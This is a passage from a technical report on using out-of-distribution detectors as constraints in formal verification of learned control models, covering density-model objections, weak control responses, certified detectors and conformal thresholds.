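Le Lan and Dinh (2020) raise a more basic objection in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, one that would hold even for a perfect density model in one dimension. An invertible change of coordinates neither adds nor removes information, but by the change-of-variables rule it divides the density at each point by the factor by which it stretches space there. The least dense 5% of the data can therefore change with the coordinates.

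Suppose a wind turbine's log records wind speed x as a fraction of the maximum, with density 2x. Wind pressure is proportional to x² and power to x³, so an engineer could record speed, pressure or power. The table shows what a perfect density model would reject in each case if it had to accept 95% of the data.

| Recorded quantity | Density at wind speed x | Rejected 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, x | 2x | speeds below 0.22 |
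| Pressure, x² | 1 | undetermined, since every value is equally dense |
| Power, x³ | 2/(3x) | speeds above 0.97 |

Le Lan and Dinh show that a conversion can make almost any distribution uniform, as it does for pressure here. They also construct conversions that rank points by density in any chosen order. They conclude that density can identify unusual inputs only with extra assumptions about which coordinates matter.

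The objection is limited, however, because conversion can't move an input into or out of the region where the data's density is above zero, as Yoon and colleagues note. For example, a wind speed of 1.5 is outside the recordings in all three units. If a query only had to exclude pairs in regions the data never reach, a perfect model could do this in any coordinates.

A trained flow with a Gaussian or Laplace base has positive density everywhere, so it needs a threshold to mark the edge of the data. The threshold's position depends on the units of the inputs. It is reasonable to give the flow the same scaled inputs as the plant model, since the aim is to find where the plant model had enough examples.

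### Alternatives to a plain density threshold

A typicality test accepts an input if its log density is close to the average for familiar data, so it rejects inputs whose density is too high as well as those whose density is too low. With a uniformly scaling flow, this replaces the latent ball with a shell,

r₁ ≤ ‖φ(v)‖ ≤ r₂.

The lower limit removes the empty centre that causes trouble in high dimensions. It also makes the query harder, because requiring a norm to be large means encoding absolute values exactly, as in the exit query. A solver can still pick any point on the shell, including points in directions that contain no data. VeriFlow's radiality tests check for this kind of gap. Kirichenko and colleagues add that the test cannot detect unfamiliar data whose densities match those of the familiar data. The test accepts every input in Le Lan and Dinh's uniform coordinates.

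Another alternative is the likelihood ratio, which compares the flow's density with that of a second model trained on more general data. The ratio does not depend on the choice of units, because changing them multiplies both densities by the same factor. But the query then needs another network at every step. With two uniformly scaling flows, the constraint has the form ‖φ₁(v)‖ − ‖φ₂(v)‖ ≤ τ, so the second norm again has to be large. The second model may also have errors that the solver can exploit. For images, a related correction adjusts the density by a complexity score, such as the size of the compressed file, but no solver could represent a file compressor in practice.

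The best argument for using these detectors in control may be that control data have few dimensions. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested a flow with additive coupling on 47 tabular datasets, most with fewer than 100 entries per record. Its average AUROC was 0.86, the highest of 14 methods. An isolation forest scored 0.80, Deep SVDD 0.77 and a one-class support vector machine 0.66. The flow's AUROC fell below 0.5 on only one dataset, where most of the other methods also did no better than guessing. A plain density threshold did better than the typicality test, and the additive flow did better than a more expressive flow with affine coupling. These results are encouraging for VeriFlow, which also uses additive coupling.

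Kim and colleagues attribute the good results to low dimension and weak correlation between the measurements. Low dimension alone may not be enough. When they reduced images from 1,024 components to 30, the AUROC for one pair of datasets rose from 0.08 to 0.35, still below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The flow also tended to do worse on datasets with strongly correlated measurements. In control logs, the controller computes the control from the state, so the two are often strongly correlated.

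An average of 0.86 is useful for ranking detectors, but it means that about one in seven comparisons between a familiar and an unfamiliar record came out wrong. In a master's thesis, *A Step Towards Understanding Normalizing Flows and their Likelihood Behavior*, de Bruin (2024) tested flows on Gaussian data, for which the true density is known. Flows with affine coupling matched this density closely on data like the training set, and also did well when only the spread of the test data changed. But when de Bruin moved the test data's centre by 0.25, the flow greatly overestimated the density of those data. In 20 dimensions, test data with this shift and three-quarters of the original spread had the same range of scores as the training data, so no threshold could separate the two.

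The density of these data is as simple as possible, and the flow had learned it well where it had examples. The two results are compatible because flows may rank typical anomalies in ordinary datasets well and still accept a whole region just outside the data. One such region is enough for a solver to find an unfamiliar input that the flow accepts.

### Plant models that barely respond to the control

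Seo and colleagues observed that a detector can miss unfamiliar inputs if it judges the plant model's output. Yu and colleagues study one cause, which is that some models respond too weakly to the control and so predict nearly the same next state whatever it is.

Their first proposition gives conditions under which the detector must accept a bad prediction. It compares a control u with a recorded control u* at the same state, and writes d for the distance between the two. It makes these assumptions for all d up to some radius r:

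- The real next state changes by at least m·d.
- The predicted next state changes by at most L_F·d, where L_F is smaller than m.
- The score depends on the predicted next state and changes by at most K per unit of change in it.

At the recorded control, let ε₀ be the model's prediction error and γ the amount by which the score is below the threshold. At the new control, the score is then at most τ − γ + K·L_F·d, and the prediction error is at least (m − L_F)·d − ε₀. The detector is therefore certain to accept a control with an error above E whenever

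(E + ε₀)/(m − L_F) < d ≤ min(r, γ/(K·L_F)).

For example, let m = 2, L_F = 0.5, ε₀ = 0.05, E = 0.25, K = 1, γ = 0.3 and r = 1. The lower limit on d is 0.3/1.5 = 0.2 and the upper limit is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The detector accepts every control whose difference d from the recorded one satisfies 0.2 < d ≤ 0.6, and the prediction error for each of these controls is above 0.25. At d = 0.6, the error is at least 0.85.

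These numbers could describe a plant that moves by 2u in one step, with a model that predicts 0.05 + 0.5u. At the recorded control, u = 0, the model is off by 0.05. At u = 0.6, the plant moves by 1.2 and the model predicts 0.35. If a wall stands at 1, the solver uses the model to prove that the plant can't hit the wall, even though it would.

Lowering the threshold by 0.2 would reduce γ to 0.1 and the upper limit to 0.2, so the detector would no longer be certain to accept any control with such a large error. But it would also cause more false rejections. Yu and colleagues stress that detection may still be unreliable when the range is empty, because the conditions are sufficient for failure but not necessary.

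Scoring the control directly also helps. If the score can change by up to K_u per unit change in the control, the upper limit becomes γ/(K_u + K·L_F). With K_u = 1, the limit falls from 0.6 to 0.2, and failure is no longer guaranteed. This is another reason to score pairs (x, u) rather than predicted states. The Gaussian detector in Nath and colleagues' planner ignores the control, so it can fail this way.

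Weak responses can easily arise in safety-critical data. In a simulated task, a car moving at constant speed had to steer around a round obstacle, and the training data contained no collisions. The data covered states near the obstacle well, but the controls there varied little because most other choices would have caused a crash. Steering has the same real effect on the car's heading everywhere, but the learned model underestimated that effect near the obstacle, even for small changes in steering.

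Yu and colleagues then changed the recorded controls near the obstacle by increasing amounts and compared three scores. The average distance to the nearest recorded transitions stayed below the threshold throughout. Disagreement within an ensemble of networks sometimes fell as the control moved further from the recorded one, possibly because all the networks had learned the same wrong response. Flow matching, which trains a network to carry predicted states gradually to a Gaussian distribution, responded best but still accepted some dangerous controls. Its score isn't a true density because it measures only the final point's distance from the Gaussian's centre and leaves out the term for changes in volume.

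To make bad predictions easier to detect, Yu and colleagues train the plant model with a penalty for predictions that change too little when the control changes slightly. They apply the penalty only where the model has many similar examples, since forcing a strong response elsewhere could make extrapolation worse. The table shows how often a random controller stayed safe when a filter replaced the controls that the detector rejected.

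| Score | Simulated car, ordinary training | Simulated car, with penalty | Real robot, ordinary training | Real robot, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 60% | 80% | 24% | 38% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 38% | 44% | 15% | 75% |
| Flow matching | 91% | 96% | 90% | 100% |

The simulated results come from 200 trials and the robot results from 50, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. On the robot, the ensemble's filter looked many steps ahead, while the other two checked a single step. In a block-pulling task like Seo and colleagues', the penalty reduced failures from 11.8% to 4.7% over 1,000 trials, but the share of runs the arm didn't finish rose from 1.3% to 5.3%. Training took about a fifth longer for the car.

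The penalty makes the model respond more to the control, but it doesn't make the response correct. Because the penalty adds up the responses to all the controls, a model of a car could avoid it by responding strongly to steering and not at all to the brakes. A stronger response doesn't always help, either. When Yu and colleagues raised the target for the block task by half, failures increased to 12.8%, slightly more than with ordinary training.

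## Certifying the detector itself

A solver can also check the detector on its own before it is added to a control query. Four kinds of guarantee are possible, and they differ greatly in what they contribute to a closed-loop proof.

| Guarantee | What a closed-loop proof gains |
|---|---|
| The detector rejects every pair within a distance δ of one known unfamiliar pair | The proof can't rely on predictions inside that ball |
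| The detector rejects every pair far enough from all the data | The proof can't rely on extreme extrapolation, but gaps between recordings remain |
| Every accepted pair lies within a distance b of a recorded pair | The distance b, which a bound on the model's error needs |
| The detector accepts a new familiar pair with at least a chosen probability | Nothing about safety, only a limit on false alarms |

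These guarantees help an engineer decide whether the detector is a sensible constraint. They don't change the control query, which already contains the detector's exact formula.

### Rejecting a whole ball

Work on rejecting whole balls began with image classifiers, where low confidence in every class marks an image as unfamiliar. An attacker can often make the classifier confident by altering an unfamiliar photograph very slightly. Researchers therefore tried to prove that confidence stays low for every image within a small distance of the photograph. A control query has no attacker, but the same kind of proof extends the result for one tested pair to the whole volume around it.

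The simplest method is *interval bound propagation*. It starts with a lower and an upper limit for each input and pushes them through the network. For a layer σ(Wa + b), where σ is the ReLU, let W⁺ contain the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. If a lies between L and U, the layer's output lies between

σ(W⁺L + W⁻U + b) and σ(W⁺U + W⁻L + b).

If the final lower bound on the score is above τ, the detector rejects the whole ball.

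The small autoencoder from the earlier examples, with c = max(0, (x + u)/2) and a threshold of 0.1, rejects the pair (0.2, 0.8) with an error of 0.3. If x and u can each change by up to δ, c can also change by up to δ, so interval bounds give an error of at least 0.3 − 2δ. This certifies rejection for any δ below 0.1. The detector actually rejects all these pairs for any δ below 0.2. The interval bound is looser because separate intervals can't represent that x and c partly move together.

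*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) uses these bounds in training. Its method, GOOD, penalizes a classifier for the highest confidence that the bounds allow around each unfamiliar training image. This lowers the classifier's confidence on such images and makes the bounds tighter. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) moves the certified part into a separate small network that distinguishes familiar from unfamiliar images. Its system, ProoD, multiplies the classifier's class probabilities by the small network's estimate of the probability that the image is familiar, then spreads the remaining probability evenly over the classes. Because the small network supplies the guarantee, the classifier can be an ordinary one and keep its accuracy.

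The table compares the ordinary AUROC with two worst-case versions. The "under attack" figure uses the most familiar-looking image that an attack found in each ball around an unfamiliar image. The guaranteed figure uses the bound for the whole ball. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs like those in CIFAR-10 but of different classes. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Method | Familiar / unfamiliar images | Radius | Ordinary | Under attack | Guaranteed |
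|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD | House numbers / CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 99.7% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| GOOD | Digits / letters | 0.3 | 99.0% | 53.8% | 3.3% |
| ProoD | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 89.8% | 46.8% | 46.1% |
| ProoD | CIFAR-10 / house numbers | 0.01 | 98.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% |

For house numbers, the guarantee barely reduces detection performance. In the other rows, the guaranteed figure is close to chance or far below it. ProoD's guaranteed and attacked figures in the main tests are never more than 1.4 points apart, so loose bounds don't explain its results, and a stronger solver would improve the guaranteed figures very little.

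An acceptance constraint also needs a fixed threshold, and the results are worse with one. Meinke and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images. For the full system, the proven upper bound on the share of unfamiliar images with an accepted image nearby was then 99.9% or more. For the small network alone, the bound ranged from 85% to 98%, but that network accepted 77% to 97% of the unaltered unfamiliar images.

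Meinke and colleagues also mention the worst case over *all* unfamiliar images, which is the relevant case for a solver. They set it aside as uninteresting because a single confidently accepted image would bring the AUROC close to zero.

The balls are also tiny. In a five-dimensional space where each coordinate runs from 0 to 1, a ball of radius 0.01 in the L∞ distance is a cube with sides of 0.02. Ten thousand such cubes fill at most about 0.003% of the space.

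### Detectors not trained for verification

GOOD and ProoD get their tight bounds from training. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) tries to certify networks that were not trained to be verifiable. These networks are random, with weights drawn from a distribution or neurons dropped by chance, and the detector uses their average confidence. The method cuts the network into layers and attaches a penalty function to each cut, so that it can bound each layer separately. Any choice of penalties gives a valid bound, so the method searches for penalties that make the bound tight.

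On the largest network tested, with CIFAR-10 as familiar data and CIFAR-100 as unfamiliar data, ordinary bound propagation guaranteed an AUROC of 0%. The new method raised this to 29.5% at a radius of only 0.001, and typically took about seven minutes per image. The strongest attack still left an AUROC of 67.4%, so the true worst case is somewhere between 29.5% and 67.4%. A detector meant for a verification query should probably be trained with bounds from the start.

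These measurements predate the clipping and output-constraint methods described earlier, so they are a poor guide to what a current solver could certify, particularly for a detector with five inputs instead of 3,072.

Detectors can also be trained against attacks, without a proof of robustness. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) reports that certified detectors couldn't compete with attack-trained ones at a radius of 8/255. But a detector's measured robustness depends on the attack used to test it. Meinke and colleagues retested ATOM, an attack-trained detector with near-perfect published scores, using a stronger attack at a smaller radius than ATOM was trained to withstand. Its AUROC on CIFAR-100 fell from 93.7% to 14.4%.

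### Rejecting everything far from the data

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, guaranteed low confidence far from the data by comparing two densities. One mixture of Gaussians describes the familiar data, and a wider mixture describes everything else. Far enough from the familiar data, the wider mixture always has the higher density, and the classifier's confidence falls to an even split between the classes.

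A one-dimensional case shows how the distance comes out of the formula. Let the familiar density be a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and the other a Gaussian with standard deviation 2, both centred on 0. Their ratio at v is

p_in(v)/p_out(v) = 2·exp(−3v²/8).

With ten classes and equal prior weights, the confidence is at most 0.1·(1 + 9·ratio), so it must be below 11% once |v| exceeds about 3.72. Meinke and Hein prove a general version, with an explicit distance that depends on the centres and widths of the Gaussians. A similar calculation bounds the confidence over a ball, using the ball's nearest point for the familiar density and its farthest point for the other.

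They then tested other detectors inside those certified balls, placed around 200 images of random noise. A detector called outlier exposure, trained on CIFAR-10 with a large set of unfamiliar photographs, had an AUROC of 98.8% on ordinary noise. On the worst image that an attack found in each ball, its AUROC was 0%. The Gaussian detector stayed at 100%, as the proof requires. But this guarantee doesn't extend to inputs near the data. When Bitterwolf and colleagues applied the Gaussian detector to L∞ balls around related images, its guaranteed AUROC was 0% on every dataset.

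ProoD gets a weaker guarantee with almost no extra computation. In this report's sign convention, its small network computes the score

s(v) = Σ_j w_j h_j(v) − b, with every w_j > 0,

where the h_j are the outputs of the last ReLU layer. These outputs can't be negative, so nothing can cancel a growing h_j. Along any straight line away from the origin on which at least one h_j keeps growing, the score eventually passes every threshold. The theorem doesn't give a distance, and it leaves out directions in which all the h_j stay constant. Meinke and colleagues searched for such directions with 100 attacks and found none. The score uses only weighted sums and ReLUs, so a ReLU solver can handle it directly.

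The box around the recordings, described earlier, gives the same protection in a control query. A flow that accepts a ball in latent space, as VeriFlow does, has a bounded accepted set even without the box, because a continuous inverse can't map a ball to an unbounded set. Neither the box nor a guarantee about distant inputs reduces false acceptances between recordings.

### Detectors with a limited slope

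A detector is *1-Lipschitz* if its score never changes by more than the distance between two inputs:

|s(v) − s(w)| ≤ ‖v − w‖₂.

If s(v) = τ + δ, every pair less than δ from v scores above τ, so the detector rejects the whole ball. The certificate requires one evaluation of the network and no solver.

In *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023), Béthune, Novello and colleagues build such detectors from layers that can't stretch distances. The weight matrices are orthogonal, so they preserve lengths, and the activation function sorts the entries within small groups. Sorting two numbers p and q takes one ReLU, r = max(0, p − q), since the larger is q + r and the smaller is p − r. A solver for ReLU networks can therefore use this detector too.

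Ordinary networks don't have a useful limit of this kind. Béthune and colleagues trained a conventional network for the same task on five two-dimensional toy datasets and found slopes of at least 27 to at least 1,421, depending on the dataset. With a slope of 1,421, a score 1 above the threshold would certify a radius of only 0.0007.

Training needs unfamiliar examples, which a one-class dataset doesn't have. Béthune and colleagues start with random points in a large box and repeatedly move them toward the current boundary of the accepted set. They prove that, with suitable unfamiliar points, the ideal 1-Lipschitz network for their training loss gives the signed distance to the boundary of the data, up to a small constant. A trained network only approximates this ideal. Their score is positive inside the data, so it has to be negated here.

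The slope limit alone guarantees that a high-scoring input is far from the data, but not that a low-scoring input is close to it. If every recorded pair scores at most τ, a pair that scores τ + δ must be at least δ away from every recording. But a network that outputs the same number everywhere is also 1-Lipschitz, and it accepts every input, however far from the data.

The detector did reasonably well on small data. Over 19 tabular datasets, its average rank among 15 methods was 7.1, compared with 4.5 for the isolation forest. On handwritten digits, its average AUROC was 95.5%, with a certified value of 89.9% at a radius of 16/255 and 57.5% at 72/255. On CIFAR-10, its average AUROC was 57.4% even without an attack. Béthune and colleagues conclude that the method suits tabular data and simple images but doesn't generalize well in higher dimensions. Most control loops with a handful of measured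 states are low-dimensional enough to suit the method.

### Covering the space with cells

If certified balls cover a region, a property certified on every ball holds throughout that region. Suppose each entry of a pair runs from −1 to 1 and we divide the space into cells with sides of 0.1. Each entry then has 20 intervals, so there are 20² = 400 cells in two dimensions and 20⁵ = 3.2 million in five.

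Béthune and colleagues' detectors have scores that are 1-Lipschitz in the L2 distance. Each cell extends 0.05 from its centre along every axis, so its corners are 0.05√n from the centre in that distance. The whole cell is therefore certain to be rejected if its centre scores more than τ + 0.071 in two dimensions, or τ + 0.112 in five. A margin of 0.05 would be enough if the score were 1-Lipschitz in the L∞ distance. With the L2 bound, keeping the margin at 0.05 in five dimensions would take about 185 million smaller cells.

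A graphics processor can quickly evaluate a small network at 3.2 million points. For a drone with 12 state variables and 4 controls, a grid of the same resolution would have about 6.6 × 10²⁰ cells, too many to check one by one.

To turn the cover into a containment guarantee, the engineer picks a distance b and checks that, for each cell, either the detector provably rejects the whole cell or every point in the cell is within b of a recorded pair. If all cells pass, every accepted pair is within b of a recorded pair.

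The margin reduces precision somewhat, even with an ideal detector. If the score is the exact L∞ distance to the nearest recording and τ = 0.2, a cell remains uncertified when its centre scores 0.25 or less. Such a cell may contain points up to 0.3 from the data, so the cover proves b = 0.3, although the true value is 0.2. Smaller cells reduce the difference.

Some detectors don't need a cover. One that scores inputs by distance to the data has b = τ by definition. A one-class support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel also has a simple bound if its weights add up to 1. It accepts v only if the weighted average of the terms exp(−γ‖v̂_i − v‖²) is at least ρ, so at least one of those terms must be ρ or more. The distance from v to some support vector is then at most

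√(ln(1/ρ)/γ).

In the earlier example with support vectors at 0 and 4, γ = 1 and ρ = 0.3, this gives a bound of 1.10, while the true distance is about 0.71. Since support vectors are training points, the bound is a containment guarantee in any number of dimensions, though it may be too large to be useful.

### The containment query

For other detectors, an engineer can give the problem directly to a solver. The containment query asks for a pair v that satisfies

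−1 ≤ v_j ≤ 1 for every entry j,
s(v) ≤ τ,
‖v − v̂_i‖∞ > b for every recorded pair v̂_i.

If no solution exists, the detector rejects every point in the box that is more than b from the data. The acceptance constraint in the control query must then include the same box.

The last line requires the pair to differ from each recording by more than b in at least one entry. In five dimensions, each recording adds a choice between ten linear inequalities, so thousands of recordings require a lot of computation. The engineer can use a well-spread subset instead, because a pair close to any one recording is close to the data. A smaller subset makes the query easier to write but may require a larger b.

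With the small autoencoder, suppose the recordings lie on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), at intervals of 0.05 in each entry. In a box that reaches up to 5, the query with b = 0.13 would return pairs such as (5, 5). In a box from 0 to 1, the query has no solution, because accepted pairs there satisfy |x − u| ≤ 0.2, so each is within 0.1 of the diagonal and within 0.125 of a recording.

This query is much smaller than the control query because it contains one copy of the detector and no controller, plant model or unrolling. An engineer has to solve it only once per detector and threshold, and the result remains valid if the controller changes, because it covers every pair in the box. But the solver has to search over all the entries of v, not just a starting state.

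A solution is also useful, because it is a specific pair that the detector accepts but the data don't cover. The engineer can record a transition there if that is safe, lower the threshold, or exclude the surrounding region with an extra constraint.

Reachability tools can already bound an autoencoder's output. In *Safety and Robustness Verification of Autoencoder-Based Regression Models using the NNV Tool*, Pal and Johnson (2022) verified a five-layer autoencoder that cleans up sensor signals of 100 time samples before they reach a controller. They modelled a brief voltage spike as a set of possible inputs and computed bounds on the reconstructed signal. For one test signal, the bounds stayed within 0.0389 of the fault-free signal at every sample, and within a tighter tolerance of 0.0233 at 95 of the 100 samples.

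That property is nearly the opposite of what a detector needs, because Pal and Johnson want a faulty signal to look normal after reconstruction, whereas a detector should reconstruct unfamiliar inputs badly. The same kind of calculation could support containment if it bounded the difference between each input and its own reconstruction. A cell would then count as rejected if that difference exceeded the threshold everywhere in the cell.

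### Conformal thresholds

Most of the control experiments described earlier chose their thresholds by *conformal prediction*, which needs only a held-out set of familiar transitions. Sort their n scores from lowest to highest, S₍₁₎ to S₍ₙ₎, and choose a desired acceptance rate α. The threshold is

τ = S₍ₖ₎, with k = ⌈(n + 1)α⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. If k = n + 1, the threshold is infinite.

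For example, nine held-out transitions might have scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.08 and 0.12. For α = 0.8, k is 8 and the threshold is 0.08. For α = 0.9, k is 9 and the threshold is 0.12. For α = 0.95, k is 10 but there are only nine scores, so the detector has to accept everything to support that acceptance rate.

The argument assumes that the data are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of the nine old transitions and the new one is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. It is among the k lowest scores with probability at least k/(n + 1), which is at least α. The argument uses no other property of the detector, so the result holds for an autoencoder, a flow or any other score.

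That generality also means the result establishes little about safety. A collapsed Deep SVDD detector gives every input a score of zero, so its conformal threshold is also zero. The guarantee holds because the detector accepts every familiar transition, but the detector also accepts every unfamiliar one.

The acceptance rate also applies only to a single transition. With α = 0.95, the chance that the detector accepts all ten transitions of a familiar run could be as low as 50%. To guarantee 95% for the run by adding up the individual risks, α would have to be 0.995, which requires at least 199 held-out transitions. An engineer can instead calibrate on whole runs, using the highest score in each.

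A new controller breaks exchangeability, and Yu and colleagues note that the guarantee doesn't automatically extend to trajectories from a changed policy. In the small autoencoder example, the old controller kept the control close to the state, and a threshold of 0.1 might accept 95% of its transitions. Under the new controller π(x) = 0.5x, the detector accepts only states up to 0.4. If states are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the acceptance rate drops to 40%. These rejections are correct, but an engineer who expected the monitor to interrupt 5% of transitions would see it interrupt 60%.

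### Accuracy on accepted inputs

Containment comes closest to what a closed-loop proof needs, because its distance b can be used in the earlier error bound ε = L·b + e. But certifying the detector cannot establish e, the plant model's largest error at the recorded pairs, or L, how fast that error can change, because both are properties of the plant and its model.

The model can be inaccurate even if b = 0. Suppose a cart moves from x to x + u when empty and to x + 0.5u when loaded, and the logs don't record the load. If each case makes up half of the data, training on the squared error produces f(x, u) = x + 0.75u. The detector correctly accepts every recorded pair, but the model is wrong for every pair with a nonzero control. With a wall at 0.9, a solver using this model proves that a cart at 0 with u = 1 stops safely at 0.75, but an empty cart would hit the wall because its next position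 would be 1.

The model's errors on the recordings would reveal this problem, since e is at least 0.25 at u = 1. Between the recordings, the proof still depends on L.
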